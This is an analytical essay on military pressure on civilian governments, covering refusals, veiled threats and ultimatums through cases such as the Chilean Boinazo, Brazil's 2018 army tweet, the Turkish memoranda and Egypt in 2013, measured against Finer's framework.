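Seeking more than non-participation is usually a sign of leverage, but trying to stop the crime itself should be an exception. At My Lai, Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers during the rescue. Nobody had ordered Thompson to kill anyone, so he could have avoided taking part by flying away. He instead threatened force against other soldiers, but they had no right to continue the massacre, and he demanded only that they let the villagers live. Using a crime to obtain something else, such as the removal of a disliked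 minister, should still count as leverage.

Of these questions, lawfulness bears mostly on whether soldiers may refuse an order, while the other three bear mostly on whether they are coercing anyone. A refusal can therefore be sincere, narrow and free of demands, and still be a serious breach of duty.

### Hindenburg, Ebert and Seeckt

Field Marshal Hindenburg threatened Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democratic leader, in December 1918, after the revolution of 9 November had put Ebert at the head of the government. Finer describes these threats (pp. 150–151) but dates them to early 1918, when Germany still had an emperor and Ebert held no government office.

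Ebert needed the army from the start. By his own account, General Wilhelm Groener, Hindenburg's deputy, telephoned Ebert on 10 November and offered the high command's support in return for help in maintaining discipline and fighting Bolshevism. On 8 December Hindenburg wrote to Ebert, urging him to call a national assembly quickly, restore the officers' authority and curb the soldiers' councils formed during the revolution.

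Ten days later a national congress of workers' and soldiers' councils voted for the "Hamburg Points", under which soldiers would elect their officers, badges of rank would disappear, and a people's militia would replace the standing army. Hindenburg said he did not recognise the vote. Groener went to Berlin and warned that the high command would resign if the government carried it out. The government put the reforms off, and they never took full effect.

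The high command's best argument was that Germany had no settled constitution that month, so only an elected assembly could lawfully abolish the army. But Ebert's government owed its position to the councils, so the officers were accepting the revolution's authority when it suited them. Nobody had ordered them to do anything criminal, and an officer who could not accept removing his epaulettes could have left the army.

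Hindenburg wanted much more than that. He was defending the command structure of the whole army and had already asked for changes in how Germany was governed. Giving up the Hamburg Points was enough for the government to keep him in his post. The prospect of his leaving gave him leverage that a government with few other reliable troops could not easily resist. When rebellious sailors held Ebert's government in the Chancellery on 23 December, Ebert had to turn to the high command for help.

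It is less certain that Hindenburg coerced Ebert. Ebert also wanted an early national assembly and distrusted the councils, so he may have been glad of an excuse to drop their reforms. If so, the threat mainly coerced his coalition partners and the congress. Some of what Groener told them was also a fair warning, since an army still bringing its men home might well have fallen apart if it had begun electing new officers.

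The army later did Ebert more harm without making any demands. When General Lüttwitz's troops marched on Berlin in March 1920, the defence minister, Gustav Noske, asked his senior officers to defend the government. General Hans von Seeckt and nearly all the others declined because they did not want German soldiers to fire on one another. The ministers had to flee.

Seeckt refused one specific act and demanded nothing in return. He may well have been sincere, since many soldiers would find it terrible to shoot their comrades. But the order would have been lawful, and defending an elected government against armed rebels is close to an army's main duty. Finer's category of failing to defend the authorities fits his refusal better than blackmail does. After the putsch collapsed, the government put Seeckt in command of the army.

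### The Israeli reservists

In January 2023 Israel's new government announced a plan to weaken the Supreme Court and give the governing coalition more control over the choice of judges. Huge protests followed, and military reservists joined them. The air force relied heavily on reserve aircrew who trained almost every week, many of them volunteering for more duty than the law could require.

In March, 37 of the 40 reserve pilots in one fighter squadron said they would miss a day's training in protest but would still fly operational missions. Yoav Gallant, the defence minister, publicly called for a pause in the legislation, warning that the dispute was harming the army. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced Gallant's dismissal, which set off more protests and a general strike. Netanyahu then suspended the plan. In July the government brought back one part of it, a bill to stop courts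 from striking down ministers' decisions as unreasonable. More than 1,100 air force reservists, including over 400 pilots, signed a letter saying they would suspend their voluntary service if the bill passed. The Knesset passed the bill on 24 July by 64 votes to 0, with the opposition boycotting the vote.

The reservists' supporters could argue that nobody owes the state risks that the law does not require, and that volunteers who may stop for no reason may also stop for a good one. The reservists had agreed to risk their lives for a democracy with independent courts, and in their view the government was changing the terms. Some also worried that weaker Israeli courts might expose pilots to arrest abroad, because foreign and international prosecutors are less likely to pursue soldiers whose own courts can investigate them credibly.

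Their opponents saw this as blackmail of parliament. Before the vote, the pilots had made their continued service conditional on its outcome. The state had trained them at great expense, relied on them for its defence and could not replace them within months. Netanyahu argued that in a democracy the army answers to the government and cannot dictate policy to it by threats. The precedent also worried people who disliked the bill. In 2005 some opponents of Israel's withdrawal from Gaza had urged soldiers to refuse to evacuate settlers, and they could use a custom of refusing service over legislation as easily as liberals could.

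On the four questions, the opponents have the better case about the July letter. Nobody had given the pilots a manifestly unlawful order, the kind Israeli judges have described as flying a "black flag" since the trial over the Kafr Qasim massacre of 1956. The bill was about judges and required nothing of pilots. They were withdrawing all their voluntary service and would resume it if the government dropped the bill. By contrast, 27 Israeli pilots signed a letter in 2003 refusing to take part in air strikes on populated Palestinian areas, which they considered illegal and immoral, but said they would go on defending the country. They may have been wrong about the law, but they refused only the missions they objected to.

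The gift argument does make what the reservists did less serious. Much like officers who threaten to resign, they were free to leave but used their leaving to influence a law. That was still a sanction, though a lawful one. It was far milder than refusing a call-up in wartime, which hardly any of them proposed. When Hamas attacked on 7 October, the protest groups told their members to report for duty, and large numbers did.

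The March protest is harder to judge. Missing one day's training while remaining available for operations looks more like a demonstration than a threat, although pilots who miss one day may miss others. The reservists also don't deserve sole credit for the pause, which came after a general strike and some of the largest demonstrations in the country's history. In January 2024 the Supreme Court struck down the July law by 8 votes to 7. The decision partly vindicated the pilots' view of the law, but it also shows that the country had another way to settle the question.

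### "You can refuse illegal orders"

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of the US Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence services, published a video addressed to people still serving in them. They said the Trump administration was pitting the military against American citizens, and that troops could and must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this seditious behaviour, punishable by death.

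The lawmakers were civilians with no service of their own to withhold, so the video was not military intervention in Finer's sense. The four questions apply to the conduct they recommended. They stated the law correctly, spoke only of unlawful acts, and did not suggest that troops ask for anything in return for obeying. Soldiers who followed their words exactly would have been doing what the military code already expects.

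The lawmakers did not specify which orders they meant (ABC News, 2026), so soldiers had to interpret the words themselves. There were two obvious and very different candidates that autumn. One was the deployment of the National Guard to American cities. Lawyers and judges disagreed about whether those deployments were legal, and a private told to guard a federal building could not be expected to know. Refusing would have put him in the middle row of the table, at his own risk, whatever support six politicians had promised him.

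The other candidate was the campaign of strikes on boats that the administration said were smuggling drugs. According to press reports, a second strike on 2 September killed survivors clinging to wreckage. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a retired navy captain who appeared in the video, later told CNN that this seemed to be a war crime if it had happened, and that he would have refused the order. He had good reason to say so, because the Pentagon's law of war manual uses firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. The video would have been more useful to soldiers, and harder to criticise, if it had given that example.

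The administration pursued the speakers anyway. Prosecutors considered charges under a law against counselling insubordination, disloyalty or mutiny in the forces, according to SAN's *Judge blocks Pentagon from punishing Mark Kelly over video*, but a grand jury declined to indict any of the six. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, censured Kelly in January 2026 and began proceedings that could reduce his retired rank and pension. In his letter, Hegseth accused Kelly of describing lawful operations as illegal and counselling troops to refuse related orders.

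In February, Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the punishment while the case continued (*Kelly v. Hegseth*, 2026). The government relied on *Parker v. Levy*, which allows the armed forces to restrict speech that would be protected elsewhere. Leon found that courts had applied that rule only to people on active duty or to speech on military bases. A serving officer who urges comrades to disregard orders can weaken discipline directly, but a retired officer is also a civilian, and a senator has a duty to speak about policy.

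OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave notice of an appeal within two weeks. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*, the Pentagon's lawyer argued that retired officers who do not want the obligations of military membership must give up the benefits, and that Kelly's later criticism of military decisions supported the inference that he had been telling troops to disobey lawful orders. But Just Security's *Lessons from the Pentagon's Empty Case Against Mark Kelly* argues that he plainly spoke of illegal orders.

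That reply is right about the words. The government's argument about inference is not absurd, since listeners do interpret general statements in light of the news. But Kelly criticised particular operations because he thought them illegal, and if such criticism turned an accurate account of the law into incitement, only people who approved of every operation could safely explain the law to soldiers. An active-duty colonel who made the same video would be in a weaker position. He could teach the rule in a classroom, as many colonels do, but broadcasting it alongside an attack on the administration would invite troops to take sides.

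### Telling the government in advance

An officer who expects to refuse an unlawful order can wait until it is given or tell the government beforehand. Telling the government early looks more like a threat, as early resignations do, but it is often more helpful.

Suppose ministers are considering ordering troops to clear a square by means that the commander considers plainly illegal. They value the result at +10 if the troops obey and −20 if the troops publicly refuse. They put the chance of refusal at 0.1, so the order seems to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the true chance is 0.6, it is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8. A commander who warns them that refusal is this likely helps them avoid a bad decision. They can then ask for a second legal opinion, choose lawful means or use the police. The warning also protects junior soldiers, who would otherwise have to decide in front of a crowd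 whether to obey.

The same notice also puts pressure on ministers, because the officers who give it are the ones who would make the order less useful by refusing it. The pressure is just as strong if the officers have misread the law. A cabinet that hears its army will not act may drop a legal plan without ever finding out who was right.

Advance signals of this kind may be more common than open defiance. *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups* (Brooks and Pion-Berlin, 2022) describes three cases in which armed forces avoided being used against protesters. In Tunisia during the Arab Spring, the army would only protect infrastructure and carry out its constitutional tasks. In Chile in 2019, military leaders publicly clarified remarks by the president that had implied he would order them to repress protests. In the United States in June 2020, General Milley and the defence secretary, Mark Esper,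 told lawmakers their concerns after President Trump suggested sending 10,000 active-duty troops to deal with protests, and Esper voiced his doubts openly. The army does not appear to have defied an express order to act against protesters in any of these cases.

Brooks and Pion-Berlin classify withholding force as a coercive tactic because it depends on the army's control of troops and weapons. This classification is sensible for studying where an army's power comes from, but it groups a refusal to massacre demonstrators with a refusal to defend a parliament. It also matters whether the army has refused anything at all. Milley and Esper lobbied against a deployment that might well have been lawful, but they did not say that the army would disobey, so their conduct raises questions about advocacy and normal channels rather than refusal.

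An officer can give notice that he would refuse an order without using it as leverage if he says which act he would refuse and on what legal ground, and tells those who can change the order, as General Song did in 1960. He should also be willing to hear the government's lawyers and to carry out a lawful version of the plan. Ministers should be more suspicious of a broad, principled-sounding promise that the army "will never act against the people", because it leaves the generals to decide who counts as "the people" each time a crowd gathers.

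## Unstated demands, timing and ultimatums

An officer who names the order he would refuse makes his meaning clear to ministers, but armies that want to pressure a government often prefer to be ambiguous. They move troops and call it an exercise, or publish a sentence about the constitution the night before a court rules. A threat needs a demand, because the target has to know what would avert the sanction, but the demand can be implicit. When a gangster tells a shopkeeper that it would be a shame if something happened to his shop, the shopkeeper knows he is supposed to pay, even though the gangster hasn't asked for money.

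Proving that a threat was made is the harder problem. If officers can threaten without stating a demand or a sanction, a suspicious minister can find a threat in almost any remark a general makes.

### Why people veil their threats

Pinker, Nowak and Lee (2008), in *The logic of indirect speech*, tried to explain why people hint at bribes, threats and sexual advances even when everyone understands the hint. They begin with a driver stopped by a policeman for running a red light. If the driver offers $50, a corrupt officer will let him go, but an honest one will arrest him. If he only wonders aloud whether they could "take care of it here", a corrupt officer will still take the hint, but an honest one will probably just write the ticket, because he could not prove in court that the driver meant to bribe him.

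A general who dislikes a policy is in a similar position if he does not know whether the government is timid or firm. Suppose his loss is 10 if the policy goes ahead, 40 if the government also dismisses him, and zero if the government drops the policy.

| What the general does | Cost if the government is timid | Cost if it is firm | Expected cost if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
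| Threatens openly | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Hints at a threat | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If the government is firm with probability *q*, he loses 40*q* on average by threatening openly, which is better than staying silent only when *q* is below 0.25. He loses 10*q* on average by hinting, which is better than either alternative unless he is certain whether the government is firm.

This depends on an assumption, which Pinker and colleagues state, that the honest officer needs clearer words before he makes an arrest than the corrupt one needs before he takes the money. When they modelled officers who all responded to directness in the same steady way, the driver did best either to offer the bribe outright or to say nothing, never to hint. They think the assumption is realistic because a false arrest has serious consequences. Governments face the same imbalance. Ministers look paranoid if they sack a popular general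 over an innocent remark, but they can quietly give in without having to prove anything. A government that will dismiss generals for hints, as Spain's dismissed Mena, removes much of the advantage of hinting.

People also hint when everyone understands what they mean. Pinker and colleagues explain this with the idea of common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An open statement can create common knowledge even when it tells people nothing new. A general and a minister may both know that the general has made a threat, but as long as neither says so, the minister can go on treating him as a subordinate. An open threat would force the minister to punish the general or admit to taking orders from him, so a weak government may want the threat left unstated as much as the army does. For this purpose deniability "doesn't have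 to be plausible, only possible". The denial may also be more convincing to people who were not there, such as voters, foreign governments and later courts.

Vague words are poor evidence that an army is making a threat, even though the theory explains why a threatening army would choose them. Hints are deniable only because innocent people sometimes say the same things. *Communication and deniability* points out that some denials are far more credible than others, so the circumstances have to be the main evidence of a threat.

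### Chile: soldiers without a message

General Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile since the 1973 coup, lost a plebiscite in 1988 and gave up the presidency in March 1990. He remained army commander, and the new president, Patricio Aylwin, had no power to dismiss him, as Human Rights Watch's *Unsettled Business* (1994) explains. That October, the lower house of Congress began investigating why the army had paid Pinochet's son. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the investigators found three cheques from January 1989, worth nearly $3 million, for shares in a rifle company. The son said he had been an unpaid go-between for friends.

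According to *The Long Road to Civilian Supremacy over the Military* (Weeks, 2000), General Jorge Ballerino, Pinochet's chief adviser, went to see the defence minister, Patricio Rojas, on 19 December 1990. Rojas told him that Pinochet must resign immediately. That evening Pinochet called every soldier in the country to barracks, which armies normally do before a battle and sometimes before a rebellion. His deputy told Rojas it was an "exercise of security, readiness and coordination". The government took the possibility of a revolt seriously, partly because soldiers in neighbouring Argentina had rebelled sixteen days earlier.

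Nobody in the army had publicly demanded anything. But Ballerino then negotiated privately with Enrique Correa, one of Aylwin's ministers, and the two men left Rojas out of the talks. The investigators did not make Pinochet testify, and a senator from the governing coalition helped them write a report that cleared him of any knowledge of wrongdoing. The file went to state agencies that both sides expected to spend years on it.

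In April 1993 the state's lawyers sent the case to a criminal court. El Mercurio de Valparaíso's *Los cheques del hijo de Pinochet y el episodio del "Boinazo"* (2016) recounts how Ballerino showed Pinochet a front page of the government-linked newspaper *La Nación* announcing that the case had reopened. Pinochet concluded that someone was running a campaign against him. On 28 May his generals met in a building opposite the presidential palace while about forty commandos stood outside in combat dress with automatic rifles and bazookas. Chileans named the affair the *Boinazo*, after the commandos' black berets. The army announced that the generals had met "in conformance with the period of military planning", and the government also denied there was a crisis.

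Ministers did not learn exactly what the army wanted until two days later, when they met Pinochet and Ballerino. The army wanted an end to the cheque case and the removal of Rojas and his under-secretary, Marcos Sánchez, whom it accused of holding up promotions and other paperwork. Members of the government visited the judge, who within days declared the case outside his jurisdiction. Sánchez lost his post the following month. The government kept Rojas because sacking him would have been too visible a concession.

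The army's silence about its demands did not weaken the threat. According to Weeks, governments that have to guess what soldiers intend often concede more. Chile had a National Security Council for such emergencies, but neither the army nor the government wanted it to meet. A meeting would have contradicted the army's story about routine planning, and the government did not want to admit that disobedient soldiers had put national security at risk.

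The evidence that both episodes were blackmail is fairly strong, because the private talks included demands that the public statements left out. The innocent labels also became less believable as they were repeated. In July 1995, when the army was resisting the imprisonment of Manuel Contreras, the former head of Pinochet's secret police, about a thousand officers gathered outside the prison for what they called a picnic. President Eduardo Frei, Aylwin's successor, ordered the state's lawyers to drop the cheque case as a gesture to Pinochet.

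### Brazil: a tweet before a ruling

On 4 April 2018 Brazil's Supreme Court was to decide whether former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was leading the polls for that year's presidential election, could stay out of prison while he appealed against a corruption conviction. The evening before, the commander of the army, General Eduardo Villas Bôas, posted two messages on Twitter, which Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2021) reprints in Portuguese. He asked in one who was really thinking of the country's good and who cared only about personal interests, and wrote in the other that the army shared the desire of all good citizens to repudiate impunity and respect the constitution, and that it "remains attentive to its institutional missions". The court ruled against Lula by 6 votes to 5, and he was in prison within days.

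Villas Bôas had not mentioned Lula, the judges or anything the army might do. Readers understood him in different ways. In replies collected in Congresso em Foco's *Comandante do Exército faz crítica à impunidade na véspera da decisão*, one asked the general to explain what such a vague phrase meant, while a supporter called it a simple and clear alert to the Supreme Court. The army's press office described the messages as personal. The government also interpreted them as harmless, saying the general was calling for common sense, serenity and respect for institutions, according to Notife's *Temer defiende al jefe del Ejército* (2018).

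Villas Bôas later contradicted the claim that the messages were personal. In a 2021 book of interviews, he said that his staff had drafted the text and that members of the army's High Command living in Brasília had then made suggestions. Brasil de Fato quotes him as recalling that the final version took the whole working day, until about eight in the evening. According to Verfassungsblog's *Brazilian Democracy Under Military Tutelage* (2021), the press reported that an earlier draft had hinted at military interference with the court, and that senior figures had toned it down. In a November 2018 interview, translated in Brasil Wire's *Army Chief Admits Threatening Supreme Court To Jail Lula*, Villas Bôas had already said of the episode, "We consciously knew we were on the edge".

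The edited statement still referred to the army's missions, and a nervous judge could easily read a threat into that. Another general, Hamilton Mourão, had spoken in 2017 of military intervention if the courts failed to deal with corruption. People who remembered this did not need Villas Bôas to say what the missions might include. His defenders could say that the editing counts in his favour, since officers who take a threat out of a draft have decided not to make it. That would be persuasive if they had replaced the threat with a promise to respect whatever the court decided.

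Brooks and Pion-Berlin describe the tweet in one place as a veiled threat and in another as part of the army's search for political allies. It was probably both, since the judges and Lula's opponents were both reading it. But the evidence of blackmail is weaker than in Chile, because no troops moved and no private negotiation is known to have revealed a demand.

### Turkey: from a hint to an ultimatum

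On 27 April 2007 Turkey's parliament held its first vote on Abdullah Gül, the governing party's candidate for president. Secularists objected to his Islamist background and his wife's headscarf. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey's 2007 Elections*, the opposition boycotted the vote and asked the Constitutional Court to annul it. Late that evening the military's General Staff posted a statement on its website. In the main sentence, quoted in Brookings' *The Old Turks' Revolt*, it said that "if necessary" the armed forces "will not hesitate to make their position and stance abundantly clear" as defenders of secularism. The military had intervened four times since 1960, so most people took this as a hint that it might do so again.

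General Yaşar Büyükanıt, the chief of the General Staff, later admitted to writing the statement himself, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. But Hürriyet Daily News' *E-memo was not coup, says former top soldier* reports that he told a parliamentary inquiry it was only a declaration and had nothing to do with the presidential election. This is hard to believe, because the statement was posted within hours of the vote.

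The Turkish government called the statement a threat, which Chile's had avoided doing. *Turkish government issues rebuke to Army* (Tavernise, 2007) quotes the government's spokesman, Cemil Çiçek, as saying it was "inconceivable in a democratic state" for the General Staff to speak against the government in this way. The army now had to act or back down, and it did not act. On 1 May the Constitutional Court annulled the vote because too few members had been present. The government called an early election for July and won it with 47 per cent of the vote, up from 34 per cent in 2002, and the new parliament made Gül president in August. Daily Sabah's *Army's notorious 2007 memo resonates little in new Türkiye* argues that the government's strong reaction made the statement backfire, though a growing economy probably helped the governing party too.

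In 1997 Turkey's generals put their demands to Necmettin Erbakan, the Islamist prime minister, in writing, but did not say what they would do if he refused. On 4 February tanks drove through Sincan, a town near Ankara whose mayor had just hosted an Islamist rally. On 28 February the National Security Council, where commanders sat with ministers, adopted 18 measures against religious influence in public life, including eight years of compulsory secular schooling and tighter control of Koran courses. The constitution required the cabinet to give the council's decisions priority, so the army was using a normal channel. Erbakan signed the measures in March but delayed carrying them out. He resigned in June, as members of parliament deserted his coalition.

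Shpak (2022) observes that the Turkish army's methods in 1997 and 2007 did not rely on armed violence. The soldiers used none, but much of the army's power to frighten Erbakan came from its earlier coups. A list of recommendations from a civilian ministry would not have frightened him.

In the memorandum of 12 March 1971, Turkey's chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the army, navy and air force stated their demand and their threat openly. They blamed parliament and the government for driving the country into anarchy, called for a "strong and credible government" that would carry out reforms, and said that the armed forces would otherwise take power themselves. State radio broadcast the text, and the prime minister, Süleyman Demirel, resigned the same day. Parliament stayed open, and Nihat Erim, a politician acceptable to the generals, formed a cabinet mostly of technocrats.

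### Egypt: a deadline with a vague demand

On 30 June 2013 enormous crowds in Egypt called for President Mohamed Morsi, elected a year earlier, to leave office. The next day the armed forces, led by the defence minister, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, gave politicians 48 hours, as a "last chance", to meet the people's demands. The armed forces said they would otherwise announce and supervise a road map for the country. The army denied that this meant a coup. Morsi refused to leave, and on 3 July Sisi removed him, suspended the constitution and installed the head of the constitutional court as interim president.

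Sisi set a 48-hour deadline but did not say whether a new cabinet, a referendum or an early election would satisfy him, and the army would judge whether the politicians had complied. If the army meant to remove Morsi unless he resigned, the ultimatum was closer to a notice of dismissal than to a bargaining position.

Sisi's best defence is that Egypt was close to serious civil conflict and that he had already given the politicians a week to reach an agreement. But Brooks and Pion-Berlin cite reports that the army had passed money to Tamarod, the movement that organised the protests, and had helped cause food and fuel shortages while Morsi was in office. If those reports are right, the army helped create the emergency it used to justify the deadline.

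### What timing proves

All these armies acted while something important was undecided or in dispute. That timing alone does not prove blackmail, because much honest advice, like a threat, is most useful just before a decision. A chief of staff who learns the night before a landing that the enemy has reinforced the beach has to say so that night. Similarly, General Song needed to tell President Rhee before the next riot that the troops might not shoot.

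Timing is therefore good evidence of a threat only when an innocent speaker would probably have chosen another moment. Suppose that, before considering the timing, a minister sees a 0.25 chance that a general's statement is a threat, and a 0.8 chance that a threat would come on the eve of the decision. If the statement is advice that is useful mainly at the last moment, an honest general might also make it on the eve with probability 0.4. The chance that it is a threat then rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 0.4. If it is a complaint that could have been made on almost any day of the year, an honest general might make it on the eve with probability 0.02. The chance that it is a threat is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.015), or about 0.93.

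Villas Bôas's complaint about impunity was of the second kind, since Brazilians had been arguing about corruption for years. He could reply that he spoke when he did because he feared unrest if the court freed Lula. But the president and the security minister were the ones who could use a prediction of unrest. Judges deciding a point of law had no proper use for the army's opinion, and neither did his Twitter followers. A reader quoted by Congresso em Foco also asked why he had posted nothing similar when the courts and Congress spared other politicians. Villas Bôas's earlier silence suggests that he was not concerned with impunity in general, though it doesn't prove this, because Lula's case was much bigger than theirs.

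Weeks also describes two disputes in Chile in which less was at stake. After a disaster in Santiago in 1993, Aylwin avoided declaring a state of catastrophe, which would have put a general in charge of the area. The armed forces resented this and complained through the defence ministry. In 1998 the government postponed the air force's purchase of new planes, and the air force commander discussed the decision with the defence minister and accepted it. Chilean officers evidently knew how to use formal channels. Weeks thinks they left them when an issue touched the army's core interests, including its unity and its commander. An honest army would also argue harder about issues that mattered more to it, but that does not explain why the Chilean army displayed bazookas.

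In early April 2007, before Turkey's governing party had chosen its presidential candidate, Büyükanıt said he hoped the next president would be loyal to secularism "not only in words, but in deeds as well", according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Turkey's Military Throw Down the Gauntlet*. He was already expressing a preference about a political appointment, but he didn't hint at a sanction. He did so later that month, after the party had nominated Gül and parliament had begun to vote.

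In an interview that September, after the ruling, Villas Bôas said he wanted the authorities to settle the question of Lula's candidacy quickly and definitively, as quoted in Congresso em Foco's *PT repudia fala de Villas Bôas sobre veto militar a Lula* (2018). This makes it harder to dismiss the tweet as a momentary lapse. In Egypt, the army had been quarrelling with Morsi for months before the protests gave it an opportunity to act. Brooks and Pion-Berlin report that it publicly contradicted him over Syria, that Sisi declined his order to meet the head of Hamas, and that Sisi sent his chief of staff to Sudan to rule out any concession in a border dispute.

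A government can also test a statement it suspects is a veiled threat by asking the officer to say publicly that the army will obey whatever the lawful authorities decide. An officer who was only giving advice can easily agree, but one who was hinting at a threat has to withdraw it or make it explicit. Asking is risky for a government too weak to survive an explicit threat, which may be why Aylwin's ministers did not try it.

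### Did the threat work?

When a government gives way after a threat, the threat may not be the reason. In Brazil there is a good alternative explanation. In 2016 the Supreme Court had ruled that people could go to prison once they had lost their first appeal. Justice Rosa Weber disagreed with that rule but had followed it in other cases, and she followed it again in Lula's, where her vote was decisive. She might well have voted the same way if Villas Bôas had not tweeted. The court abandoned the rule in November 2019, again by 6 votes to 5, and Lula left prison.

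For similar reasons, it is uncertain whether the army's statement influenced the Turkish court's ruling. A former chief prosecutor had been making the quorum argument since December 2006, and the opposition had already filed its petition when the army posted its statement. Some of the judges may have been afraid, but others probably agreed with the argument or shared the army's dislike of Gül's party.

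In Chile, the evidence of army pressure is stronger for some concessions than for others. The judge gave up the cheque case within days of a visit from members of the government, who had just heard the army's complaints, so the link is close. The link is weaker for the trials of officers accused of murder and kidnapping under Pinochet. Military courts closed fourteen such cases in 1993, and a church legal organisation dated the change to the *Boinazo*. Human Rights Watch thought the reasons were "not entirely clear", because judges also disagreed about how to apply a 1978 amnesty law. But it blamed army pressure for Aylwin's proposal to speed up the investigations while keeping them secret, which collapsed when his coalition split over it.

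This uncertainty affects how much power these armies really had, but it does not excuse the officers.

### Means and results on Finer's ladder

The 1971 memorandum exposes a flaw in Finer's four levels. Influence and blackmail are means of swaying a government, while displacement and supplantment are results. Since Finer allows for displacement by threat (p. 87), a threat can count as either blackmail or displacement.

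Which category the memorandum belongs to may depend on how the ministers responded. Demirel resigned, so it led to displacement. If he had persuaded the generals to let him stay and carry out their reforms, the same text would have been blackmail. If he had refused and they had taken power as they had threatened, it would have ended in supplantment. Similarly, the pressure on Erbakan looks like blackmail in March 1997, when he signed the 18 measures, and like displacement in June, when his cabinet fell.

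The ladder also has gaps. The Japanese army brought down Saionji's cabinet in 1912 without using or threatening violence, so the case does not meet Finer's definition of displacement. Brooks and Pion-Berlin recount that in Bolivia in 2019, the army refused President Evo Morales's request to put down protests over a disputed election and later advised him to step aside, which he did. If this was only advice, the army removed a president by persuasion, and the ladder has no place for that. But advice to leave means something different when it comes from an army that has just declined to protect the president.

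Separating means from results makes the cases easier to compare.

| Means | Government kept its policy | Government changed its policy | Cabinet or president fell | Civilian rule ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | US admirals, 1949 | Powell on gay and lesbian service, 1993 | Bolivia, 2019, if it was only advice | |
| Threats | Turkey, 2007 | Chile, 1990 and 1993 | Turkey, 1971 and 1997 | |
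| Force | Algiers, 1961 | | Brazil, 1955; Egypt, 2013 | Burma, 1962 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Egypt could go in the last column because, although the interim president was a civilian, Sisi held most of the power and became president in 2014.

Finer combined the two scales because he wanted to know how completely armies take over in different kinds of society, and whether a cabinet survives matters a great deal to that question. He also listed the methods of intervention separately in chapter 10, so he had the materials for a table like this one. But his combined scale is less suited to judging officers, because it makes the gravity of what they did depend on whether a prime minister loses his nerve.

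Grading a threat by what the officers demand would be fairer. The Turkish commanders of 1971 demanded a new government, so they were attempting displacement from the moment their text was broadcast on the radio, whatever Demirel did next. The Chilean army mostly demanded that the state drop a prosecution, which is blackmail, though its demand for the removal of Rojas and Sánchez was a small step towards choosing the government. Sisi's demand was too vague to classify confidently by this test, and his officers could later say it had meant whatever suited them.

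The flaw does not blur the boundary between influence and blackmail, because both are means.

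## Judging disputes that mix several kinds of pressure

Officers who want to change a policy seldom rely on one method. Over a few months, the same generals may brief the president, talk to reporters, leave an option out of a paper and hint that they might resign. Such a dispute is hard to place at a single level on Finer's ladder, so it helps to look first at how each act affected the president's decision.

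### Sorting dissent by how it works

Brooks and Pion-Berlin offer the main alternative to the ladder. They define military dissent as military leaders' efforts to resist political leaders' initiatives on the armed forces' missions, deployments, activities, resources or organisation. They sort the tactics into four categories by how each puts pressure on political leaders (pp. 4–5).

Domestic political tactics make a policy politically harder to pursue. Officers criticise it in public, expose wrongdoing or recruit allies among legislators and social movements. Bureaucratic tactics are possible because officers know more than ministers about the armed forces and carry out ministers' decisions. Coercive tactics use force or withhold it. Organisational tactics build opposition inside the armed forces. In the 1960s, for example, Egypt's military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, won a following among officers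 by giving them access to homes, cars and imported goods. He later used their support to resist President Nasser's approach to the crisis that led to the 1967 war with Israel.

The bureaucratic category covers conduct that Finer's levels miss. In the 2000s President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal gave the army a list of officers he wanted to make generals. The army removed several of the names without arguing. When Wade did promote some of his favourites, the army gave them non-combat jobs and scheduled them for early compulsory retirement. In Brazil, President Fernando Henrique Cardoso wanted to replace the army, navy and air force ministries with a single ministry of defence. The services put off agreeing on a response, and the new ministry did not exist until 1999.

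Neither army persuaded or threatened the president. Finer's definition of intervention (p. 23) fits both cases, because each army substituted its own policy for the government's by failing to act, but none of his four levels of intervention fits them.

Advice and threats both affect how ministers value an option, while withholding an option changes what they can choose from. Suppose a president could send 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 soldiers to a war, with results worth 1, 6 and 4 respectively. If the generals present only the smallest and largest options, the president will send 40,000 and get a result worth 4 instead of 6, even if everything the generals said was true. Officers who carry out a decision slowly affect its results after the choice has been made. A president who chose the option worth 6 may get results worth only 3, and may wrongly blame the policy.

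These methods work best when the government does not notice them, unlike a threat, which must be noticed to work. Looking for a demand and a sanction will not detect them. They are not always milder than blackmail, because a minister who is threatened at least knows there is something to resist.

Brooks and Pion-Berlin drop Finer's ranking by seriousness. Their coercive category ranges from coups to slowing an advance, as Argentine soldiers did in 1987 when approaching a base that mutineers had seized. They suggest judging dissent by its competing effects on civilian control, democracy, policy and success in war. This approach makes sense for researchers who want to know how often armies resist governments, including in countries that look calm, but a minister deciding whether to dismiss a general needs to know how serious the offence was. The sorting is also untidy in places, since delay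 counts as bureaucratic when officers hold up a new ministry but coercive when they hold up troops.

Golby (2021), in *Uncivil-Military Relations*, ranks the conduct of politicians who court the army for partisan gain. Golby considers gravity the most important of four criteria, and separates symbolic uses of the military from coercive ones. Adding a similar scale to Brooks and Pion-Berlin's categories would restore much of what the ladder provides.

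They classify threats to resign as domestic politics, with the Curragh as their example (p. 6), because such threats rebuke a leader or a policy. Finer calls the same conduct pressure. Both labels can be right, since theirs describes how the threat works and his what kind of act it is. But the Curragh is an odd example of the domestic category, because the Liberal government already faced a furious opposition. Gough's officers added the prospect that it would have no army willing to go to Ulster, which is closer to withholding force. The domestic category better suits a lone chief of staff who threatens to explain his departure on television.

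### When civilians hand over the decision

*Erosion of Civilian Control in Democracies* (Beliakova 2021) describes how civilian control can weaken without a coup when the military competes politically with the government or disobeys it, or when the government defers to the military. Beliakova found that armed conflict inside a democracy increases the military's involvement in government but does not lead to coups.

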